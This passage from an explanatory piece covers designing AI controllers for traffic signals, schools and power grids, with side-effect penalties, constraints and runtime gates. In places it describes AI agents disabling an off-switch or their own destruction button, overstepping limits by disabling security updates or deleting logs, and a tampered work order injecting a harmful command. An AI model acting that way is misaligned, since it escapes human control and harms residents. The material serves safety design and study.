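ERCOT recommended the average for planning. An agent that used the separate values to decide whom to disconnect for an hour would cut 168 megawatt-hours from homes rather than one from small businesses. The value for small businesses is so high partly because they use little electricity, which turns a moderate cost per outage into a very large cost per megawatt-hour. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load for Alberta* likewise puts the overall value towards the lower end of its range when an outage mostly affects homes.

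The survey also asked the two groups different questions. Businesses estimated what an outage would cost them, while households said whether they would pay a stated fee for backup power. A poor household might refuse the fee because it can't afford it, even if an outage would harm it badly. Brattle found that income, among other characteristics, influenced households' answers. Researchers can instead ask how much compensation people would want for an outage, which a household's budget doesn't limit in the same way. Brattle also sent every invitation by email, which left out households without internet access, and about 3% of the households it contacted completed the survey. It adjusted the results to match the population's income and other characteristics, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences between the households that responded and those that didn't.

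Households in which someone's health depends on electricity offered to pay more than other households to avoid a short outage, but about the same to avoid a long one. A long outage probably still harms them more than it harms others. They may have offered as much as they could afford, or expected to go somewhere else.

The household values would also lead an agent to concentrate outages. The average household would pay $7.03 to avoid one hour without power but only $14.48 to avoid four. Disconnecting four households for an hour each therefore costs $28.12 on this scale, almost twice as much as disconnecting one household for four hours. An agent using these prices would leave one neighbourhood off for the whole evening even if sharing the outage required no extra energy. The price of a three-day outage is just $43.60, which is hard to reconcile with what Texans went through in February 2021.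 Brattle cites research suggesting that people may not know enough about long outages to value them well.

### Can a city avoid choosing weights?

An optimiser can find the best signal timing only after someone has set the weights, for example by deciding whether a second spent waiting at the kerb should count once or twice. Residents can reasonably object that this is a political choice, which a city should leave to councillors and to engineers who know the streets. They could add that surveys of what people will pay only make an unequal choice look technical.

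The usual reply is that every timing plan already implies weights. Suppose the city runs the 120-second cycle at the example junction while 400 people cross each hour. Pedestrians lose about 11,800 seconds and people in cars save 7,200. The plan reduces the weighted total only if a second of a pedestrian's time is worth less than 0.61 seconds of a car occupant's. With 1,000 pedestrians an hour, the threshold falls to 0.24.

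Simple rules of thumb also imply weights. According to Mead & Hunt, Washington, DC, gives pedestrians a Walk signal without requiring them to press a button wherever an average of more than 0.5 pedestrians arrive per signal cycle. At that threshold, if people arrive independently, nobody comes in about 61% of cycles. The city accepts some delay to cars at empty crossings so that people on foot can rely on the signal.

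The reply is correct, but an implied weight can be the result of an oversight, and it shouldn't become official policy merely because it is already in use. An engineer who never measured pedestrian delay, for example, didn't judge a pedestrian's time to be worth a quarter of a driver's. Writing weights into an agent also makes errors in them more harmful. An engineer can set the usual practice aside on learning that there is a school around the corner, whereas an agent applies its formula to every green light and, like the cars on Pan and colleagues' ramp, may find the situations in which the formula is most wrong.

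Still, refusing to state a weight doesn't remove the trade-off, and it makes the trade-off harder for residents to challenge. The council should set the weights, and engineers should show how much each decision depends on them. Many decisions depend on them very little. If pedestrians' waiting time counts once or twice and each car carries between 1.15 and 1.52 people, the threshold in the example is between 117 and 308 pedestrians an hour. Under all these assumptions, the longer cycle saves time with 50 pedestrians an hour and the shorter one saves time with 500. The council needs to debate only the junctions that fall within the threshold range. It can publish its choice as a number of pedestrians per hour, which residents can compare with their own count at the junction.

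## Can a general penalty on side effects protect residents?

Weights protect residents only from harms that a designer has thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward counts only the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short-circuit a socket, and nobody can list every possible harm. The paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, so that the agent would prefer ways of reaching its goal that disturb little else.

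Amodei and colleagues expected most side effects to be harmful, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves. This is less convincing in a city whose signal timings already favour drivers over pedestrians, because a penalty on change would help preserve those timings. They also pointed out that side effects are only a proxy for harm to other people, which is what matters. If everyone likes a change, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

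### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

An impact measure has two parts. The baseline is the state of affairs *s′* with which the designer compares the actual state *s*, and the deviation *d* is a number for how far apart they are. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s, s′),

where *r* is its ordinary reward and β is the amount of reward that one unit of impact costs. With a suitable β, a robot walks round the vase, because the detour costs little. A robot told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

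A simple choice of *d* is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done one thing it can't undo, the penalty is at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed counting how many states have become harder to reach:

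d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here *S* is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and *x* stands for each of them. *R(s, x)* measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If the fastest route takes *N* steps, *R* is γ^N, where γ is a number such as 0.99. If there is no route, *R* is 0. Where chance plays a part, *R* is the expected value of γ^N under the agent's best plan. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count. An undiscounted version sets γ = 1, so *R* is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach.

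Krakovna and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so agents with the simpler penalty took the quickest route. Agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

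At a road junction, relative reachability barely penalizes an agent for making someone wait. Suppose the agent acts every five seconds and has held the avenue's green while one person waits to cross. Under the old timing plan, that person would already be on the far side. The agent could still get them there in three steps, so for the state "this person has crossed", *R* falls from 1 to 0.99³, or 0.97. The agent is penalized for this loss of 0.03, averaged in with all the other states, at each step until the person crosses, and not afterwards. In the undiscounted version there is no penalty at all. The loss per step is the same after ten minutes as after ten seconds, because *R* depends on what the agent could do next and not on what it will do. An agent that never shows Walk therefore keeps a nearly perfect score as long as it could still show it.

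By contrast, if an agent cuts power to someone who relies on a home oxygen concentrator and that person dies, every state in which they are alive becomes unreachable. In both versions, *R* falls to 0 for all those states and stays there. Relative reachability handles this kind of harm best, but only if the agent's model of the world includes the person. A model of the grid may contain only line flows, voltages and the output of each plant. All of these return to normal when the power comes back, so the agent would receive no penalty for the death.

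A milder example comes from Stockholm's schools, where frequent setting changes could wear out the control units early. The wear is permanent and the software's metric didn't count it, so a general penalty should cover it. But the model would have to include the number of changes each unit has left, and a designer who knew to include that could have limited the changes directly.

The exact calculation is also too large for most real systems because it compares every pair of states. Even without pedestrians, a junction with four approaches and up to 20 cars on each has 21⁴, or 194,481, combinations of queues, which makes about 38 billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead.

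### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of extra goals and computes

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|.

*Q_i(s, a)* is the most reward for goal *i* that the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best at goal *i*, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's total reward is

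R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where *R* is now the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the *Q_i(s, no action)*. Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer happened to write the goals.

Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues assigned random rewards to the states of their grid worlds, and as few as five such goals were enough. They argue that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that can still pursue random goals can probably still pursue the one its designers should have given it. Their five tests included not pushing a crate into a corner, not bumping into a person and not disabling an off-switch. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its grid passed all five. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because it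 compared only the immediate effects of its actions.

This method can register a wait at a junction if one of the goals is to show the waiting person a Walk signal soon. Suppose the signal is worth one point and loses 10% of its remaining value for every five-second step before it appears. The old plan, which counts as "no action" here, would end the cars' green now and show Walk one step later, so *Q* is 0.9. If the agent extends the green by 30 seconds, *Q* is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The difference is 0.42, and dividing by the scale of 0.9 gives 0.47. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for the extension is 0.31 points. The agent would still extend the green if that saved ten cars 12 seconds each, which earns a full point in the reward for vehicle delay described earlier.

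The result depends heavily on the 10%. Turner and colleagues' default was 0.4% per step, which gives the same extension a score of 0.024 instead of 0.47. When they made the agents much less patient, ordinary moves counted as large impacts and the agents became reluctant to move. The scaling also removes the effect of crowd size. If 40 people are waiting and the agent has one such goal for each of them, the penalty and the scale are both 40 times as large, so the scaled penalty is the same as for one person.

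A penalty based on random goals would probably be small for a pedestrian's wait, since 30 seconds later the agent could pursue nearly all of those goals as well as before. To protect pedestrians, the designer therefore has to add "show Walk soon" to the list of goals. But a designer who has thought of that can put pedestrian delay directly into the reward, with a weight that a council can debate.

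The penalty also applies when the agent becomes better able to pursue a goal, so the agent would be penalised for showing Walk earlier than the old plan did. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent that expects to be switched off can improve its prospects for almost every goal by preventing that, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In their tests, agents penalised only for losses did disable the off-switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only harmful changes, which leaves the agent free to help people but gives up the protection against disabling the off-switch.

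### Keeping future tasks possible

A third method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) add this reward to the ordinary one:

β D(s) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s).

*F(i)* is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and *V_i(s)* is the expected value of γ^N, where *N* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from *s*. β is the importance of future tasks. *D(s)* is 1 when the current task is over. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the chance of the task ending at any given step.

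In this form, the reward encourages meddling. In one grid world, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. No future task can involve the dish once the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt first. To prevent this, the researchers replaced *N* with the larger of two numbers: the steps the agent needs from the actual state, and the steps it would have needed had it followed a baseline policy, such as standing still. The agent then gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible under the baseline policy.

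When nothing depends on chance, the corrected reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so it protects someone waiting to cross just as weakly. The designer could raise *F* for tasks such as getting everyone at the kerb across, but would again have to think of those tasks first.

The corrected method avoided both meddling and side effects in every grid where the researchers could compute it exactly. On the largest grid, which had only three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the calculation caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

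For the exact agents, the researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent collect its full reward for the current task. That works when the agent can walk round a box without losing any reward. At a busy junction, giving one group another second of green usually means taking it from another group, so the same rule would protect pedestrians only when it could do so without delaying drivers.

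### What counts as doing nothing?

A grid-world agent can stand still, but a signal controller has no obvious way to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If switching off the controller leaves the signals dark, the baseline is an uncontrolled junction where people may get hurt, and a five-minute wait looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

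*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that this problem affects every task that needs continuous control, and that researchers have to solve it before using impact measures for such tasks. Traffic signals and power dispatch both need continuous control.

"Doing nothing" could also mean leaving the current light as it is. The agent could then hold the avenue's green indefinitely without penalty, while giving pedestrians their turn would count as an impact.

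The old timing plan is a better baseline. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing an agent with a policy known to be safe, even if it isn't very good, and a city can easily simulate its old plan. The designer still has to decide when the comparison starts, and each starting point gives the agent a different incentive.

The simplest choice is to measure side effects against the city's state on the day it installed the agent. In the sushi restaurant, this made agents with relative reachability take the dish away, because the customer eating it would change the starting state. Suppose a school opens near the junction and hundreds of children start walking to school. The agent would be penalized for this change, even though residents chose it and the agent didn't cause it. It could reduce the penalty by making the crossing so slow that parents drive their children instead.

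The designer can instead run the old plan in a simulation from the first day and compare the real city with the simulated one. New pedestrians then appear in both, so the agent has no reason to drive them away, but it may have a reason to undo its own good work. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under many versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. An agent running a power grid could do the same if it earns a reward for each neighbourhood it reconnects after a storm. The neighbourhood would have stayed dark without the agent, so disconnecting it again would bring the city closer to the baseline.

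Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing the agent's next action, at every step, with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent is therefore penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this comparison, and an agent using it with relative reachability passed their sushi, vase and box tests.

However, it also removes the reason to repair damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so closing the door earns no credit. In a city, an agent might send traffic down a residential street while a crash blocks the main road. Once the diversion is in place, leaving it there counts as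 doing nothing, even after the main road has reopened.

For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends going back to a comparison from the start. Lindner and colleagues think neither version is satisfactory. They want the agent to undo the effects of the steps it took toward its goal, such as opening the door or diverting traffic, but to preserve the results of achieving it, such as the rescued vase or the restored power. Telling the two kinds of effects apart requires a model of what causes what, and they describe the problem as unsolved.

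Comparing outcomes over a long period has a further weakness in traffic, where small changes spread. A car that misses one green light reaches the next junction later and meets different cars there. By evening, most vehicles in the district are in different places than they would have been under the old plan, and almost none of these differences matter to anyone. According to Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on such differences either stops the agent from acting or has to be so weak that it also fails to prevent serious harm. Comparing average queues instead of individual cars would help. They also suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes, which would average out chance events, but they knew of no one who had built such a measure.

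The baseline could also be a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. This could work for setting the temperature in a school, but not for timing every green light.

### Putting other people's welfare into the reward

Relative reachability and its successors measure what the agent itself can do. A person at the kerb matters only as something the agent could move to the other side. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's expected welfare into the reward instead. For people who are present while the agent acts, the reward at each step is

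α₁ r₁ + Σ_i α_i Σ_j P(r_ij) r_ij,

where *r₁* is the agent's own reward, *r_ij* is one possible version of what person *i* wants, and *P(r_ij)* is the probability that this version is correct. The α's, which the paper calls "caring coefficients", set how much each person counts.

The researchers tested this approach in a grid world where two agents each need the same key to finish a job. When the first agent gave the second a coefficient of zero, it left with the key, and the second couldn't finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so it was worthwhile at any coefficient above 1/90, or about 0.011. At coefficients above 1, the first agent let the second go first. The total score was the same as when it only returned the key, but the first agent was now the one delayed.

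At a junction, this formula is almost the same as the weighted sum in the previous section, with each α as a weight. It mainly adds a way to handle uncertainty about what people want. If someone standing near the kerb has a 70% chance of wanting to cross and a 30% chance of waiting for a friend, each second of delay counts as 0.7 seconds.

Other versions of the formula use the worst case, the worst-off person or only the losses. In one test, an agent had to leave a toy somewhere for several others to use. When it considered their average welfare, it put the toy near most of them. When it considered the worst case, it put the toy as close as possible to the farthest one. When it counted only losses, it left the toy where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them. A city would have to choose similarly between reducing total waits and reducing the longest waits.

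The method requires a lot of information about people. The designer has to estimate what each person wants and how likely each estimate is, predict how people will behave, and put their gains and losses on a common scale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not work out how to get this information, though they suggest observation, simulation or asking the public. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, the agent's designers may believe it is helping people when it isn't. The estimates are fairly easy for pedestrian delay, since nearly everyone who presses the button wants to cross soon. They are much harder when the utility has no record that a household needs medical equipment.

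Later researchers have tried to protect people without knowing what they want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how much influence a bystander's actions have on what happens next. They trained assistants to help one user in random 5×5 grids that the user shared with a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's powers and objective. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers also tried counting both people's influence equally. In the 106 grids where an assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, this raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse.

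Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability can miss this kind of loss, because a state may remain reachable even though the bystander can no longer influence it. The cyclist in Pittsburgh who felt that pressing the button made no difference described something similar. But people can be better off with less influence. Walk signals at busy crossings in Washington, DC, come on without anyone pressing a button, which benefits pedestrians even though a button there would have no effect.

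Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many different goals that person could achieve, and how reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has two. They combine people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where *I_h* is person *h*'s power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the least powerful count. Suppose everyone has one bit and ξ is 3. If one person loses that bit, no gain to seven others can make up for it. An agent with this objective would be very reluctant to leave one household helpless so that its neighbours could run their air conditioners.

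The approach is still theoretical, and it needs a model of how people would behave under every goal they might have. It could also make a system harder to remove. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the agent usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help.

### Could a city use one now?

No impact measure appears in the published descriptions of Surtrac, Green Light and SOLIDA. The experiments described here on relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all took place in grid worlds, as did those of Alizadeh Alamdari and Yang, so they provide no evidence about real junctions, buildings or power grids.

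Lindner and colleagues raise two more objections that would matter to a city. One is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty doesn't help, since the agent would shut the plant down rather than switch to the process that produces oxygen. A traffic agent penalized for every change to a queue might likewise leave one wheelchair user stranded on a traffic island rather than reroute 200 cars and delay each by a minute.

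They also object that the right penalty strength may be hard to find. Designers are usually advised to start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent does something useful, but the useful range may be so narrow that they go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength automatically, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after harmless ones. This kept violations close to a chosen rate in coding tasks and text-based games. However, somebody still has to recognise each harmful outcome, and many cities don't record, for example, how long people wait to cross the street.

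*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the usual order by putting a limit that protects the people affected ahead of the agent's own objective, which the agent pursues only within that limit. For harms that a city can already name, such as a five-minute wait or a disconnected oxygen concentrator, this approach is simpler than any of the penalties and easier to check.

An impact measure may be more useful as a warning of harms that nobody has named. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high score as a sign that the agent should ask for feedback. An operator reviewing a switching plan could then see that it would permanently rule out an unusual number of future states, and look for the reason. The score would only need to rank plans roughly, so the city wouldn't have to decide how many minutes of vehicle delay one unit of impact is worth.

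## Which actions should the agent be unable to take?

Some harms are serious enough that a city should never let an agent accept them in exchange for a better score. For example, a signal could release traffic while someone is still in the road, or a hospital could lose power. A constraint on the agent's actions can rule these out, but someone has to choose the limit, decide what it applies to, and make sure the agent can't bypass it.

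### Limits on averages and limits on every action

Designers of learned controllers usually describe a junction or a building as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost that the agent has to keep under a limit. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that will

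maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where *J_r* is the expected reward, *J_c* is the expected cost to residents, such as the average wait to cross, and *d* is the limit. A common way to train such an agent uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The agent adjusts π to raise *L*, while the training program adjusts λ. When the average wait is above the limit, λ rises, which increases the agent's penalty for waiting. When the average is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. This is almost the same as adding weighted losses to the score, except that the city chooses the limit and training sets the weight.

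At the earlier example junction, pedestrians wait 20.8 seconds on average in a 60-second cycle and 50.4 seconds in a 120-second cycle. If the limit is an average of 30 seconds and people arrive at a steady rate, the agent can run the long cycle 31% of the time. It will probably do so at rush hour, when drivers gain most. Each second added to the average wait saves car occupants 243 seconds in total per hour, so λ settles at about 243. With 400 people crossing each hour, a second of a pedestrian's time then counts as much as 0.61 seconds of a car occupant's. The limit therefore puts a value on people's time even if the council chose it to avoid doing so, and the council should ask the supplier for λ.

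An average can also hide very long waits. If 95% of people wait 15 seconds and 5% wait 300, the mean is

0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 300 = 29.25 seconds.

The agent meets its 30-second limit even though one person in 20 waits five minutes. These could be the same people every day if the agent always serves their crossing last. A limit on the proportion of long waits is stricter, but if up to 1% of people may wait over 90 seconds, that 1% could still wait an hour.

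A limit on every action solves this problem. Suppose the Walk signal has to appear within 90 seconds of someone pressing the button, and ending the cars' green safely takes six seconds. Once 84 seconds have passed, the software removes "hold the green" from the agent's options, and the agent chooses from those that remain. This works with any agent, trained or not, and an engineer can check the signal's log afterwards to see whether the limit was kept. A limit on the average is harder to guarantee, because the agent may exceed it while λ is still adjusting, and an agent that learned to stay within it in a simulator may not do so on the street.

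### How long people get to cross

Boston has a limit of this kind on crossing time. Franklin-Hodge, in his article for the Eno Center for Transportation, writes that a 45-foot crossing gets at least 20 seconds regardless of the traffic. The figure follows from the Boston Transportation Department's *Signal Operations Design Policy* (2023), which sets a minimum Walk signal of seven seconds. Someone who steps off the kerb at the last moment must then have time to reach the other side at 3.5 feet per second:

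7 + 45/3.5 = 19.9 seconds.

Anyone slower than that may still be in the road when the cross traffic gets a green light. A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second and starts at the end of the Walk signal would be about 13 feet short of the far kerb. Boston's engineers may therefore assume 3 feet per second near schools, hospitals and similar places, which raises the total to 22 seconds. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) recommends considering 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people routinely cross, which raises it to just over 23 seconds.

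The national rules are in the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*. The 11th edition is current, with a revision that took effect on 5 March 2026. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes the changes as minor technical corrections and editorial changes. States can adopt the manual directly or issue their own version.

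The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's version of the manual also includes Boston's two numbers, but as guidance. A Walk signal "should" last seven seconds, though engineers may shorten it to four where pedestrian numbers and needs allow, and the walking speed of 3.5 feet per second is also guidance. The manual does require the signal to provide whatever clearance time the engineer has calculated, including at least two seconds of steady Don't Walk before cross traffic moves.

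The manual also recommends a second check, for a slower person who starts from the button as soon as the Walk signal appears. If there is no button, the person starts six feet behind the kerb. At 3 feet per second, a 45-foot crossing then takes 51/3 = 17 seconds, so Boston's 19.9 seconds are enough. With a seven-second Walk signal, the second check adds time only on crossings longer than 105 feet.

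The difference between "should" and "shall" matters more for an agent than for an engineer. Most engineers will follow the guidance unless they have a reason not to. An optimiser limited only by the mandatory rules can gain almost three seconds per cycle for cars by using a four-second Walk signal at every crossing, so the city has to program the guidance as a limit. Boston lets its engineers depart from the policy if they document the reason and the department approves, but it doesn't have to give software the same freedom.

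A minimum crossing time doesn't limit how long people wait to cross. The Boston Transportation Department wants signal cycles to be as short as possible and requires engineers to report pedestrian delay, but its pedestrian rules set no maximum wait. They do limit when a signal can skip the Walk phase. Walk has to come on without a button press wherever pedestrians turn up in more than half of all cycles, and at many downtown junctions from 7am to 11pm.

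A city that wants to add a maximum wait should first calculate the lowest limit each junction can meet. If two 45-foot crossings take turns and each needs 20 seconds, the shortest possible cycle is 40 seconds. Someone who just misses a seven-second Walk signal then waits 33 seconds, so no timing plan can keep every wait below 30. The average wait in the same cycle is only 13.6 seconds, so a 30-second limit on the average would be easy to meet.

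### Limits for rooms and circuits

In buildings, the Swedish recommendation of 20 to 24°C can serve as a limit if it applies to each room separately. The agent controls a room's temperature only indirectly, through the water temperature, the fans and the thermostat, so an open window can still make the room cold. The designer can forbid heating setpoints below 20°C during lessons, a rule the software can always obey. If a room still gets too cold, this can trigger an alarm or a return to the ordinary controls.

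Fresh air is easier to guarantee because the agent controls the fans directly. The Public Health Agency of Sweden advises that schools supply about 7 litres of outdoor air per second for each person, plus 0.35 litres for each square metre of floor. For 25 children in a 60-square-metre classroom, that is

25 × 7 + 60 × 0.35 = 196 litres per second,

or 7.8 litres per child. By the earlier formula, carbon dioxide would settle at about 930 ppm. With this as a minimum, the agent could not halve the airflow during a lesson, however much heat that would save. It would need to know when a class is in the room, though. If it assumes a full class throughout the school day, it wastes heat on empty rooms, and if it relies on a timetable, it needs somebody to keep the timetable correct.

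For load shedding, the simplest limit is a list of protected circuits that the agent can't switch off, such as those supplying hospitals. The other circuits need a limit on how long an outage may last, but a severe shortage can make that limit impossible to meet. Suppose no circuit may be off for more than two hours in any eight. When supply is 10% short, a utility can meet this limit as long as protected circuits account for no more than 60% of demand. When it has to cut a quarter of demand, as in Texas in 2021, it can meet the limit only if no circuits are protected.

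Every action available to the agent could therefore break a limit. The utility has to decide beforehand which limit the agent may break first, and that should presumably be the two-hour rule rather than the limits that prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Without such a ranking, the agent might do nothing when inaction is most dangerous.

### Checking each command before it reaches the grid

A language model might not follow these limits if they are only written into its instructions. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A separate program, called a runtime gate, therefore has to enforce the limits by checking each action before it takes effect. The gate on the Greek grid model described earlier held back certain kinds of action until an operator approved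 them. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that predicts what each command would do to the grid.

Suppose a tampered work order instructs the agent to open a heavily loaded line, supposedly to clear an error code. The agent has no login for the grid's controls. It can only propose one of four kinds of command to the gate: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at one point, or do nothing. The gate first checks the command's form, such as whether the line exists and whether any numbers are within range. The malicious command passes this check because the line exists.

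Next, the gate applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state and calculates how power would flow afterwards. It checks that the network would stay connected and that no line or generator would exceed its limits. It also checks how much demand would be disconnected, both in total and at critical points. In symbols, the gate computes

G(x, a) = 1[a has a valid form] × 1[f(x, a) ∈ S],

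where *x* is the grid's current state, *a* is the command, *f(x, a)* is the predicted state and *S* is the set of states that satisfy every limit. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The gate releases the command only if *G* is 1. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits that would have been broken, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

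The gate also logs every decision. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. This would help an investigator check whether someone has edited the record to hide a bad decision.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard model network with 14 connection points and 20 lines. No language model took part. A random source, set to propose unsafe commands 84% of the time, stood in for an agent under attack, and 421 of its 500 proposals were unsafe. The test compared four ways of handling them:

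| Check before release | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Form of the command only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The text filter caught attacks that used obvious phrases but missed those that were disguised or hidden in a retrieved document. TwinGridShield checks the effect of a command and ignores its wording. It blocked no safe commands and took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, though the test grid had only 14 points, far fewer than a real one.

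The zero is limited evidence of safety, as Rafy acknowledges. The same grid model determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate would block, so the result mainly shows that the program does what its author intended. A second test, in which the gate's model was wrong, is more informative. When the lines' true capacity was 20% below the value in the model, the gate released 30% of the unsafe commands. Even a 5% error let 10% through. Errors of up to 20% in measured demand let through only 5.6%, because an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate in another.

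If the ratings might be 20% too high, an operator can add a safety margin by having the gate hold every line to 80% of its rating. This would prevent all the overloads that the error causes. But a line correctly rated at 100 MW would then be limited to 80 MW, and in a shortage the utility might disconnect people to protect a line that was never in danger. Rafy regards the size of the margin as a question of operating policy. It also affects residents, who could lose power unnecessarily if the margin is too large or risk a wider failure if it is too small.

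The release rule also causes a problem in emergencies, because it requires the grid to be completely safe after each command. If five lines are overloaded, the gate blocks a command that would relieve three of them, because two would still be overloaded. Rafy's second test left out cases where the grid was already unsafe, so it doesn't show how the gate performs when operators most need help. An agent that repairs faults step by step, like the one Rojas and colleagues built, would need a looser rule, such as releasing any command that relieves some lines and makes nothing else worse.

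The gate also does not protect a neighbourhood from repeated outages, because it checks each command separately. If the utility recorded each circuit's past outage hours, the gate could check every command against a limit on those hours too.

### An early example: Google's data centres

Layered limits of this kind go back at least to 2018, when an AI system began to control the cooling in several Google data centres directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that an earlier version from 2016 had only made recommendations. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the software could do it alone.

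The new system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded actions that it had little confidence in or that broke the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state, with a gradual changeover to avoid jolts. Operators could also return to conventional rules at any time.

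Checking twice protects against a fault in one program or in the connection between them. It doesn't help if both programs use the same wrong number, which is why TwinGridShield released unsafe commands when the line ratings were wrong.

The developers kept the system within a narrow range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Cooling efficiency was still 12% better than the historical level at launch and about 30% better after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the safeguards were triggered, so it is hard to judge which of them mattered. Google had more reason to be careful than a city contractor might, because the servers at risk were its own.

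### Limiting access, speed and scale

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published more general advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which mainly covers agents based on language models. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximize a computer system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. This is the same problem as a signal controller that improves traffic flow by never letting pedestrians cross.

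The agencies' main recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. They imagine an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. When someone asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its access allows it to. An agent that moves a few seconds of green light between streets doesn't need to be able to change the minimum crossing time, switch the signals off or edit the record of how long people waited. It also shouldn't be able to give itself more access. If the agent has no means of taking an action, the city doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement or on a gate's predictions.

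Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices. The agencies suggest them to interrupt long-running tasks and malicious activity, but a city can also apply them to physical changes. If a signal's cycle length can change by at most 5 seconds at a time, going from 60 to 120 seconds takes 12 cycles, or about 18 minutes, during which an operator watching the junction could intervene.

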